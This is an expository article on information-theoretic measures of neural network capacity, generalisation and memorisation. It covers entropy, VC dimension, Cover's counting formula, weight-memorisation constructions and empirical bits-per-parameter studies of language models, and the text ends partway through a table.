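# Information-Theoretic Measures of Neural Network Capacity, Generalisation and Learnability

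## Bits, capacity, generalisation and learnability

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. An input passes through a series of layers, and the values a hidden (intermediate) layer produces are the input's representation at that layer. Many networks have more weights than training examples, enough to store the examples outright, yet they still predict well on new data.

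Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication, measures information in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Researchers have counted the bits that an architecture could store, the bits that a hidden layer keeps about an input, the bits that the weights keep about the training examples, and the bits in the shortest description of the trained network. They have long disputed whether "compression" in one of these places makes networks perform well on new data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that studies differ in what is compressed, so it is unclear whether they describe one property or several that share a name.

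### Learning from examples

A training set is a collection of n examples, each usually an input with a label, such as a photograph and the word "cat". Theorists normally assume that all examples, both those in the training set and new ones, come independently from one probability distribution. The loss is a number that scores a prediction on one example, and lower is better. The simplest loss for classification is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate.

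The generalisation gap is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training set. An image classifier with 2% error on its training set and 9% on new images has a gap of 7 percentage points. A small gap does not by itself mean that a classifier is accurate. One that guesses at random between two equally common classes is wrong about half the time on both training and new data, so its gap is close to zero.

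Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, explain how the generalisation gap arises. If a predictor is fixed in advance, its training loss is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new data. Training breaks that condition because it uses the examples to set the weights, which may then fit accidents of the sample that do not recur in new data.

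Learnability is whether a given training method finds a good predictor from a feasible amount of data and computation. A related formal concept in learning theory is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A class of functions is PAC learnable if, for any error tolerance α and failure probability β, some algorithm needs only a finite number of examples to return, with probability at least 1 − β, a function whose expected loss is within α of the best in the class, whatever distribution the data come from. The definition that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give doesn't limit computing time, so a class can be PAC learnable even if every algorithm that learns it takes too long to be practical.

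### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

A fair die with eight sides is enough to illustrate the main quantities.

**Entropy** is the average number of bits needed to describe a random quantity X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Each face of a fair eight-sided die has probability 1/8, so the entropy of a roll is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A loaded die that lands only on the four even faces, with equal probability, has an entropy of 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since its result is rarely a surprise.

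**Mutual information** is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. Suppose X is the roll of a fair eight-sided die, which has 3 bits of entropy, and Y records only whether the roll is above four. Four faces remain possible in either case, so the remaining entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information I(X;Y) is 1 bit. I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

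**KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy) measures the cost of describing outcomes from a distribution P with a code built for another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate the KL divergence with an eight-sided die that always lands on even numbers. A code for a fair die uses 3 bits per roll, but 2 are enough for the loaded die, so the divergence is 1 bit. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because a code built for the loaded die has no codeword for an odd number. The order of P and Q therefore matters. Mutual information is also a KL divergence, which compares the joint distribution of X and Y with the distribution they would have if they were independent (Yu, Sanchez Giraldo and Principe, *Information-Theoretic Methods in Deep Neural Networks*).

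The **data processing inequality** states that processing cannot create information. If a layer computes Z from the input X, and the next layer computes T from Z alone, then I(X;T) ≤ I(X;Z). For example, let X be the roll of a fair eight-sided die. If Z records which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8 contains the roll, it holds 2 bits about X. If T records only whether the roll was above four, it holds 1 bit. Z does not record whether the roll was odd or even, so no later layer can recover this. If the task is to predict whether the roll was odd or even, Z holds 2 bits about the input but none about the label.

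### Why loss is a code length

When outcomes are sent in binary, a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, lets the receiver tell where each codeword ends. A codeword of ℓ bits begins a fraction 2^−ℓ of all possible bit sequences. No sequence can begin with two different codewords, so these fractions add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. Probabilities obey the same constraint, so any code implies a probability of 2^−ℓ for each outcome, and any probability p implies a codeword of −log₂ p bits, apart from rounding. For four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly these lengths, and their average length equals the entropy, 1.75 bits.

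Arithmetic coding encodes a whole sequence at once, so it doesn't have to round each symbol's code length to a whole number of bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) illustrates this with the string "AIXI". The model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The letter I has probability 0.6 after A, so the coder narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36, a width of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. After the last letter, the coder outputs 0101010, the shortest binary string that identifies the remaining interval. More probable sequences leave wider intervals, which take fewer bits to identify.

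The usual training loss for classifiers and language models, known as log-loss or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms, this loss is the code length in bits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, state that the expected code length for a sequence is at most the entropy of the data, plus the KL divergence of the model from the data, plus 2 bits. The 2 bits are an overhead for the whole sequence, which is negligible for a long text. A better model could reduce the divergence but not the entropy.

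For example, if 90% of days are dry, the entropy is 0.47 bits per day. A forecaster who always gives dry weather a 50% chance has an average loss of 1 bit, made up of 0.47 bits of entropy and 0.53 bits of divergence. A forecaster who always gives it a 99% chance has a lower average loss of 0.68 bits, of which 0.21 bits is divergence due to overconfidence.

The code length of data under a model does not include the bits needed to describe the model itself. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), a study of language models as compressors, acknowledges that a receiver needs the model's parameters to decode the data, so strictly their bits should count as well. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to compress 1 gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. At 2 bytes per parameter,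 the model itself takes up 14 gigabytes, and including it raised the total to 1,408.9% of the text's original size. At those rates, the model and its compressed text would together take up less space than gzip's output only beyond about 60 gigabytes of similar text.

The ideal length for a complete description of a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs the string. No algorithm can compute it for every string, so practical methods can find short descriptions but cannot prove that none is shorter.

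A short code also does not guarantee that anyone can predict the data. Mazor and colleagues proved this under the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Under that assumption, an efficient compressor can reduce some data exactly to their entropy, but every efficient model that predicts the same data one symbol at a time has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the data. A better training method would not help, because the result applies to every efficient predictor of this kind. For compressors that preserve the alphabetical order of their inputs, as arithmetic coding does, efficient compression and efficient prediction are equivalent to within 2 bits.

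### Four objects to measure

Bits can describe the architecture before any data arrive, the hidden representation, the trained weights, or the data.

The capacity of a network architecture can mean either the most information the network can store or the richness of the functions it can represent. In *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021) distinguish the richness of a whole family of functions from the complexity of one member. For example, the family ax² + bx + c can represent any quadratic, but setting a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 gives a straight line. Similarly, a trained network may represent a much simpler function than the most complex one its architecture allows.

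The usual measure for a representation Z is I(X;Z), the information that the layer keeps about the input X. Two common measures for the weights W are I(W;S), the information that they hold about the training set S, and description length, the number of bits in a code from which the trained network can be reconstructed exactly. I(W;S) depends on how the weights would have differed with another training set, so it cannot be determined from a single trained network. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), a paper on compressing trained models, a short enough description can guarantee performance on new data, limit memorisation, and indicate how much learnable information the training data contain. For the data, the measure is the code length under a model, with or without the bits needed to describe the model.

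| Measure | Object | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | Architecture | The architecture only | What is the largest set of points that the network can label in every possible way? |
| Bits per parameter | Architecture and its training method | Many training runs, on random data | How much can the network store in practice? |
| I(X;Z) | Representation | A trained network and many inputs | How much does a layer keep about its input? |
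| I(W;S) | Weights | Many training runs, on different training sets | How much do the weights depend on the particular examples? |
| Description length | Weights | One training run | How many bits are enough to rebuild the trained network? |
| Code length | Data | A model and the data | How well does the model predict these data? |

The needs in the third column often determine the choice of measure. Both mutual informations involve quantities with thousands or millions of dimensions, and Yu and colleagues report that the number of samples a popular family of estimators needs grows exponentially with the information being estimated. Yang and colleagues favour a measure based on description length largely because it needs only one training run.

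### What "compression" can mean

A network that correctly labels 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, might produce only two patterns of activation in its last hidden layer, one for each class. Knowing the pattern then narrows the possible photographs from 1,000 to 500, so I(X;Z) is 1 bit out of a possible 10 or so, which is severe representation compression.

If the labels are replaced with the results of 1,000 coin flips, a large network can still be trained to reproduce every one. The last layer may again produce two patterns, with I(X;Z) again about 1 bit. But anyone who has the photographs and the network can recover all 1,000 flips, so a description of the weights must average at least 1,000 bits. The cat and dog labels impose no such minimum, because they follow from what is in the pictures. Weight compression, meaning weights that hold little information about the training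 set or have a short description, is therefore possible with the cat and dog labels but not with the coin flips.

The coin-flip labels do not compress either. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 1 reduces the labels' code length to zero, but sending the network takes at least the 1,000 bits it saved. So I(X;Z) can be low even when neither the weights nor the data compress. Yang and colleagues cite a published construction of the same type, an encoder that memorises the training labels and still counts as compressed by the classical measure.

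Geometric compression means that the representations of one class lie close together, whatever their mutual information with the input. Dividing every activation by ten brings the points ten times closer together but leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the scaling is reversible. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed studies that had reported falling I(X;Z) during training and concluded that many of their plots were consistent with geometric compression instead. Low mutual information does not imply geometric compression either. In a toy model, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, obtained low mutual information either by clustering the points tightly or by adding strong noise, but only the clustering produced geometric compression.

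### Data-independent measures and the worst case

A data-independent measure depends only on the architecture, not on the inputs, the labels or their distribution. VC dimension, the standard example, has the same value for a network that learnt to tell cats from dogs as for one with the same architecture that learnt coin flips, although the second can do no better than chance on new flips. A guarantee based only on such a measure must hold for every distribution and every setting of the weights, including the worst. *Recent advances in deep learning theory* (He and Tao, 2020) therefore calls these guarantees worst-case bounds.

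The price is easy to calculate in the simplest case, where one just counts the functions that a network could represent. A network with d parameters of 64 bits each can represent at most 2^(64d) functions. For a class of N functions and an error rate between 0 and 1, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the following limit on the gap, which holds with probability at least 1 − β:

gap ≤ √(2 ln(2N/β) / n)

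With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 42, or 4,200%. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the bound to 10 percentage points would take about nine billion examples.

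## Counting what an architecture can store

A network with P parameters of b bits each can compute at most 2^(bP) different functions, one for each setting of the parameters. N points have 2^N possible yes-or-no labelings, and a network that can reproduce all of them needs a different function for each, so N cannot exceed bP. A million 16-bit parameters can store at most 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes, whatever the architecture and the training method.

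Networks store less than this ceiling because different settings often give the same function. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change the output. A layer of 100 units has about 2^525 orderings, which wastes about 525 bits. That loss is small in a network with thousands of weights. The ceiling does not show how much of the remaining capacity is usable, but there is an exact count for a single unit.

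### Cover's count for one unit

A linear threshold unit, or perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The bias, a constant term, is the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The weights define a flat boundary through the origin, and the unit labels each point by which side of the boundary it falls on.

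Thomas Cover's 1965 paper gives a formula for the number of ways a linear threshold unit can label a set of points. Friedland and Krell (2018), in *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the formula to the 19th-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which for a unit with n weights means that any n of the points are linearly independent.

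Let T(N,n) be the number of ways that a unit with n weights can label N points. Suppose that N − 1 points already have labels and a new point arrives. Every labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of all N. It extends to two if some boundary that produces it passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts that point on either side. Boundaries through the new point have one fewer degree of freedom, so they produce T(N−1, n−1) labellings of the old points. This gives

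T(N,n) = T(N−1,n) + T(N−1,n−1)

One point has two possible labels, and a unit with one weight can only produce one labelling and its reverse, so T(1,n) = T(N,1) = 2. From these starting values the recursion gives Cover's formula, in which C(N−1,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1:

T(N,n) = 2 Σ C(N−1,k), summed over k from 0 to n−1

For three weights and six points, the result is 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32, half of the 64 possible labellings.

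| Points | Labellings that a unit with three weights can produce | All labellings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 88% |
| 5 | 22 | 32 | 69% |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 50% |
| 9 | 74 | 512 | 14% |
| 12 | 134 | 4,096 | 3% |

The row for four points includes the well-known case of a unit with two binary inputs and a bias, which has three weights and four possible input patterns. The two labellings it cannot produce are exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and the reverse of XOR.

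The share in the last column equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than n heads. When N = 2n, this is exactly one half. The more weights a unit has, the more sharply the share falls from nearly one to nearly zero as N/n passes 2. A unit with 1,000 weights can produce all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 points, whereas it can produce only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points. A unit with many weights can therefore store almost any random labelling of slightly fewer than 2n points. Each random label is one bit, so the unit's storage capacity is about two bits per weight.

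Writing down a weight can take more than two bits, even when the storage capacity is two bits per weight. Maass, in *Perspectives of Current Research about the Complexity of Learning on Neural Nets*, gives the example of a unit that receives two binary numbers and outputs 1 if the first is larger. If each number has 32 digits, some of the unit's weights must be at least 65,536 when written as integers.

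### VC dimension and learnability

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points for which a count like Cover's includes every possible labelling. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) defines it through the growth function Π(N), the largest number of labellings that a class of functions can give to any set of N points. The class shatters a set of N points if it can produce all 2^N labellings. The VC dimension is the largest N for which Π(N) = 2^N, and it is infinite if there is no largest N. A threshold unit with n weights has VC dimension n, since it can label some set of n points in every way but misses at least two labellings of any n + 1 points.

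A network's VC dimension is at least n if it can shatter one set of n points, however unusual the points. The VC dimension therefore describes the most favourable set of each size, and the network may be unable to shatter other sets of that size.

For binary classification, a class of functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, apart from a technical condition that holds in practice. If the VC dimension is a finite V, the growth function is at most N^V + 1, which is a tiny fraction of 2^N for large N. A function from the class that fits many labels is then unlikely to have done so by chance. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters some set of 2N points for every N. Suppose fair coin flips determine the labels of these points and a learner sees N examples. At least N points remain unseen, and the examples give no information about their labels. Some function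 in the class labels all 2N points correctly, but the learner will be wrong on at least a quarter of them on average.

Maass also gives a sufficient number of examples. Suppose that some function in the class makes no errors, and that training finds a function that fits every example. With probability at least 1 − β, its error on new data is at most α if the number of examples is at least the larger of

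(8V/α) log₂(13/α) and (4/α) log₂(2/β)

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can succeed on every distribution with substantially fewer examples. Even with enough examples, finding weights that fit them can be intractable. Maass cites a proof of this by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest for a network of only three threshold units.

### A worked bound for a deep network

Most modern networks use smoother units than the perceptron. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its total if this is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with P weights, biases included, and L layers lies between

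c · PL log(P/L) and C · PL log P

where c and C are constants. For threshold units, the corresponding figure is proportional to P log P and does not grow with depth. A threshold unit passes on a single bit, whereas a ReLU passes on a number, and later layers can extract further digits from it.

Their paper also has an upper bound with explicit constants, which for a ReLU network is

V ≤ L + S log₂(4eR log₂(2eR))

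S is the sum, over all layers, of the number of weights in that layer and all earlier ones, so weights near the input count several times. R is the sum, over all layers, of each layer's number of units times its position in the network. The constant e is about 2.718.

A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output can sort 28 × 28 pixel images into two classes. It has 78,500 + 10,100 + 101 = 88,701 weights. S is 78,500 + 88,600 + 88,701 = 255,801, and R is 100 + 200 + 3 = 303. The bound on the VC dimension is about 3.9 million.

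With this value, Maass's formula requires 2.2 billion examples to guarantee an error of at most 10%. Even guaranteeing an error of at most 100%, which is true of any classifier, would require 114 million, so the bound is vacuous for 60,000 training images. A tighter estimate of the VC dimension would not change this. If the true value were only one per weight, or 88,701, the formula would still require 2.6 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 100%. Like any worst-case bound, the formula has to cover distributions on which a network that fits its training set does badly on new data.

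### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity takes the actual inputs into account, though not their labels. It is the average, over random labels σ of +1 or −1, of the best agreement that any function f in the class achieves with those labels:

R = E [ max over f of (1/N) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If the functions output +1 or −1, R equals 1 for a class that can fit every random labelling of these inputs and is close to 0 for a class that can barely do better than chance.

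Suppose a class of functions has a VC dimension of 100. On a set of 100 points that it shatters, its Rademacher complexity is 1. On 100 copies of the same image, each function gives every copy the same label, so the best function can only match the majority of the random labels. The Rademacher complexity is then about 0.08, although the VC dimension is still 100.

This measure can reflect the size of the weights as well as their number. Hu and colleagues report a lower bound for ReLU networks that multiplies the layers' spectral norms, the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch an input. Ten layers contribute a factor of 1,024 if each has a norm of 2, but a factor of 1 if each has a norm of 1. Hu and colleagues conclude that both VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are too high to give much practical guidance for networks with many more parameters than examples. If a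 network can fit any labelling of its training inputs, its Rademacher complexity takes the maximum value of 1, and the bound on the generalisation gap doesn't rule out any possible gap.

### A network as a channel for labels

The physicist David MacKay treated storage as a problem in communication. A sender and a receiver have the same N points, but only the sender has the labels. The sender trains a threshold unit on the labels and transmits its weights. The receiver runs the unit on the points to recover the labels. If the labels are coin flips, all the receiver's information about them must come from the weights. Cover's count gives the probability that a unit with n weights can reproduce all the labels, which is 100% up to n points, 50% at 2n points, and close to zero well beyond that.

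Friedland and Krell extended these two thresholds from one unit to a whole network by adding the capacities of its units. According to their sizing rules, a network with P weights can reproduce every labelling of up to P points, which is one bit per weight without loss, and half of the labellings of 2P points, which is two bits per weight. For the image classifier above, the thresholds are 88,701 and 177,402 points. They present these thresholds as upper limits for random data and expect real data, which have patterns, to need fewer weights.

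Friedland and Krell tested the rules on networks with up to four inputs and eight hidden units, restarting failed training runs up to 20 times. Networks with k inputs and h hidden units could learn every labelling of about hk + 1 points, which is 2h fewer than the theory predicted. For four inputs and four hidden units, that means about 17 points instead of 25. The 50% threshold was close to twice the lossless one, as expected. These results came from training with the L-BFGS optimiser. With stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which are more common for deep networks, the same networks mostly failed to fit the data. Capacity measured this way therefore depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

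The weak step in the theory is adding up the capacities of individual units. Researchers had often conjectured that the VC dimension of a network of threshold units could not greatly exceed the sum of its units' VC dimensions. Maass disproved this by showing that the VC dimension of a network with three or more layers can grow in proportion to P log P. His result concerns favourable sets of points, whereas Friedland and Krell's rules are for points whose positions follow no pattern. For ReLU networks, however, the rules also fail as upper limits on random points, provided that no two points are extremely close together. The rules are better treated as a rough guide to what ordinary training achieves.

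### Memorising N points with about √N weights

A real number has unlimited digits, so in principle a few weights can hold any amount of information. In an extreme case that Maass describes, Eduardo Sontag constructed a network that has infinite VC dimension with only two inputs and two hidden units. Its units use a smooth, steadily increasing activation function that Sontag designed for the purpose.

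ReLU networks can exploit the digits of their weights too. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that about √N weights are enough to memorise any N labelled points, if the points are not too close together or too far from the origin. "About" here ignores logarithmic factors. For a million points, their construction works roughly as follows:

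1. The first layers project the points onto a line and stretch it until any two points are at least 2 apart. Rounding then gives each point a different whole number as its address.
2. The designer divides the points, in order along the line, into about 1,000 groups of 1,000. For each group, one long integer contains all the addresses in binary, one after another, and a second contains all the labels. These integers become weights of the network.
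3. When an input arrives, the network finds its group and retrieves the group's two integers. Successive layers extract one address at a time and compare it with the input's own. When they match, the network outputs the label in the corresponding position.

The network is 12 units wide and about √N layers deep. Substantially fewer weights would not be enough, because a ReLU network's VC dimension grows at most in proportion to the square of its number of weights.

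Using fewer weights requires more precision in each one. Each long integer has to hold the labels of about √N points, so it needs at least about √N bits. About √N weights of this size contain about N bits in total, as the bP ceiling requires. Vardi and colleagues proved that the same trade-off is unavoidable at intermediate sizes, where a network that memorises N points with N^(1−ε) weights, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, needs about N^ε bits per weight. With 32-bit weights, a network needs at least 31,250 weights to be able to memorise any yes-or-no labelling of a million points.

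The distance between points matters because each point needs a different address. Sontag proved that a network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to memorise every set of N points if there is no minimum distance between them. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that the number of parameters must also grow in proportion to N when the minimum distance shrinks exponentially as N grows.

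For points that are further apart, they proved that a network can be wider and shallower than Vardi and colleagues' construction, as long as its width times its depth is about √N. The number of weights is roughly the width squared times the depth, so adding capacity through depth takes fewer weights than adding it through width. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million points would need 10,000 weights at width 10 and depth 100, but 100,000 weights at width 100 and depth 10.

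Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, obtained a similar result for transformers, the architecture of most language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, such as words or parts of words, and its self-attention layers combine information from different tokens. They proved that about √N parameters are enough to memorise one label for each of N sequences, again if different tokens are far enough apart. Sequence length has almost no effect on the number of parameters needed, because the same weights process every token.

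In Kajitsuka and Sato's construction, the transformer converts each token to a number, and a single self-attention layer averages these numbers to give each sequence its own identifier. The remaining layers look up the label much as a ReLU network does. The parameters again need about √N bits each, for a total of about N bits. About √(nN) parameters are enough to memorise a separate label for every token in N sequences of length n. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that this number is close to the minimum for a simplified form of attention, but left the question open for the standard form.

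All of these constructions choose the weights by hand. Vardi and colleagues left open whether ordinary training can find weights that memorise N points with far fewer than N parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random facts and measured only about two bits per parameter in the larger ones, including the parameters in the table that stores a vector for each token.

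### The most that a hidden layer can carry

The limits so far concern what the weights can store about a set of labels. An architecture also limits how much a hidden layer can keep about its current input. *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures* (Foggo and Yu, 2020) defines this limit as the largest mutual information I(X;Z) between the input X and the hidden layer Z that any setting of the weights can reach.

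They derived a formula for a single layer without an activation function, whose inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and whose outputs include Gaussian noise of variance σ². The sum of the squared weights may not exceed a budget F. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, the formula reduces to

max I(X;Z) = (k/2) log₂(1 + F/(kσ²))

where k is the number of inputs or the number of units, whichever is smaller. With 100 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and a budget of 150, a layer of 50 units can carry at most 50 bits about the input, and a layer of 10 units at most 20 bits. With 100 units the maximum is 66 bits, and further units add nothing because there are only 100 inputs.

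The most information a chain of layers can carry is the smallest of the layers' individual maxima. In a fully connected network, the narrowest layer is therefore the main influence on this limit. Foggo and Yu suggest using this to design networks. If theory indicates roughly how much information a representation should keep, the designer can size the narrowest layer so that it cannot carry much more.

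The result requires both the noise and the weight budget. Without noise, I(X;Z) is typically infinite for continuous inputs, and with an unlimited budget the weights could amplify the signal until the noise was negligible.

The formula also requires an input distribution, but no labels or training, so the same architecture can have different maximums for different kinds of data. If the variance of every input falls from 1 to 1/4, the maximum for the layer of 50 units drops from 50 bits to 20. When the variance is uneven, the best weights concentrate the budget on the directions in which the inputs vary most, and if the budget is tight, they are zero in the other directions.

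## Measuring storage by training on random data

Researchers measure how much a network stores in practice by training it on random data and counting the bits that end up in the weights.

### The procedure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of language models in five steps:

1. Generate n sequences of random tokens. Morris and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, each an independent and uniform choice from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits.
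2. Train a network on these sequences until further training adds little.
3. Compute the code length of each training sequence under the trained network, −log₂ p(x), and subtract it from 704. Count a negative result as zero. The sum over all the sequences is the number of bits stored.
4. Repeat with larger datasets. The number of bits stored grows with the dataset at first and then levels off. The highest value is the network's measured capacity.
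5. Repeat with networks of other sizes, and fit a line to capacity against the number of parameters. The slope is the number of bits per parameter.

For example, a network that gives every correct token a probability of 1/2 needs 64 bits to encode a sequence, so it has saved 640 of the 704 bits.

The data have to be random because a language model can shorten the code for an English sentence either by storing the sentence or by learning English, and the code length does not distinguish between the two. Random tokens contain no language to learn, so any saving must come from stored information about the training sequences, as it does with coin-flip labels. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, checked this on 1,024 sequences that their models had not seen. The apparent saving was less than 0.25 bits per sequence in every run.

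### About 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues based the procedure on a definition of memorisation. They divide the information that a trained model holds about its training data into two parts: generalisation, which concerns the process that produces the data, and unintended memorisation, which concerns the particular dataset. Unintended memorisation is

H(X|Θ) − H(X|Θ,Θ̂)

where X is the dataset, Θ is the true process and Θ̂ is the trained model. It is the number of bits by which the trained model shortens a description of the dataset for someone who already knows the process. Suppose the training text contains the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic needs few bits to encode the answer even if it never saw that text, so a correct answer is not evidence of memorisation.

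An experimenter usually has only one dataset and one trained model, so Morris and colleagues use code lengths instead of entropies. A reference model θ stands in for the true process, and the unintended memorisation of an example x is

log₂ max{p(x|θ̂), p(x|θ)} − log₂ p(x|θ)

For random tokens, the reference is known exactly. It gives every sequence a probability of 2^−704, so the formula reduces to the saving in step 3. The sum over all examples is a lower bound on the information the model stores about the dataset, because it omits information that concerns only combinations of examples.

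They trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The models had one to eight layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and each run lasted a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step. One model had eight layers, a width of 256 and 6.86 million parameters. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, it stored up to 25.1 million bits, or about 3.65 bits per parameter. This equals the information in 35,700 of the random sequences. It is 3.1 megabytes, stored in weights that take up 13.7 megabytes.

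The fitted slope for the bfloat16 models was 3.64 bits per parameter. The average of the individual models' ratios was 3.51 in bfloat16 and 3.83 in float32, which uses 32 bits per weight. Individual bfloat16 models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9, so 3.6 is a typical value rather than a constant. These figures are all lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best weights.

The fitted slope also predicted how much a two-layer model stored when Morris and colleagues varied the length of its 4,096 training sequences. With 16-token sequences, the dataset contained 721,000 bits, and the model stored 715,000 of them. With 256-token sequences, the dataset contained 11.5 million bits, far more than the model could hold. It stored 2.44 million, within 1% of the prediction. Tan and colleagues obtained a similar capacity, 3.95 bits per parameter, when they retrained all 2.2 million weights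 of a model already trained on Wikipedia text.

### Two bits of knowledge per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts written in ordinary English. They generated biographies of invented people, choosing each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. These attributes carry 47.6 bits per person. The sentences around them follow English grammar, which a model can learn, so Allen-Zhu and Li counted the loss only on the tokens that state a name or an attribute. With losses in bits, their capacity ratio is

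R = N [(log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name) + (log₂ S₀ − ℓ_value)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P is the number of parameters. The average losses per person are ℓ_name for the name and ℓ_value for the attributes.

Even a perfect model has a name loss of log₂ N, because it cannot predict which of the N people the next biography describes. With 10 million people, each name therefore contributes log₂(160/10) = 4 bits. Each person's attributes add 47.6 bits, so the total for all 10 million people is 516 million bits.

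The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the peak ratio was just over 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models learnt a dataset almost perfectly if it contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, so 287 million parameters are enough to learn the data about the 10 million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the peak ratio was about 1 bit per parameter.

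An exposure is one appearance of a fact, usually in new wording. Varying the wording had little effect on the number of bits stored, but models that saw many versions of a biography could learn to answer questions about the person. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on a single version could recite it but answer almost no questions about it. Bits per parameter therefore does not measure whether a model can use what it stores.

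At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This estimate depends on their assumption that these 20.5 billion words contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

### Logarithmic width and linear capacity

Basareh and colleagues argued that earlier studies had underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. They used facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, like "Paris, capital of, France", but chose the objects at random. With n entities and three relations there are N = 3n facts, and each object carries log₂ n bits. For each N, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact. An automated search tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay. Every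 training step used the whole dataset, and each fact appeared up to 40,000 times during training.

The width d that the transformer needed grew only with the logarithm of N:

d ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Doubling a large dataset adds about two units of width. The transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, where d is its width, so its parameter count grows as (log N)², where N is the number of facts. If capacity were proportional to the layer's parameter count, that count would have to grow at least as fast as N. A statistical test rejected both linear and power-law growth of the width over the tested range of 45 to 49,920 facts.

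The apparent conflict with linear capacity comes from leaving out the embedding table. Each entity is a separate token with its own row of d trainable numbers, so the table grows with the number of entities. For the largest dataset, the paper's figures give:

- **Information:** 49,920 × log₂ 16,640 ≈ 700,000 bits
- **Transformer layer:** 12 × 19² + 15 × 19 = 4,617 parameters
- **Embedding table:** (16,640 + 3) × 19 = 316,217 parameters

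Dividing by the layer's parameters alone gives 151.6 bits per parameter, and dividing by all 320,834 parameters gives 2.18. The layer cannot be storing all the facts, because even at 32 bits per parameter it has room for only 148,000 bits. Most of the information must therefore be in the table.

| Facts | Width needed | Bits per parameter, without embeddings | Bits per parameter, with embeddings |
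|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.33 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.00 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
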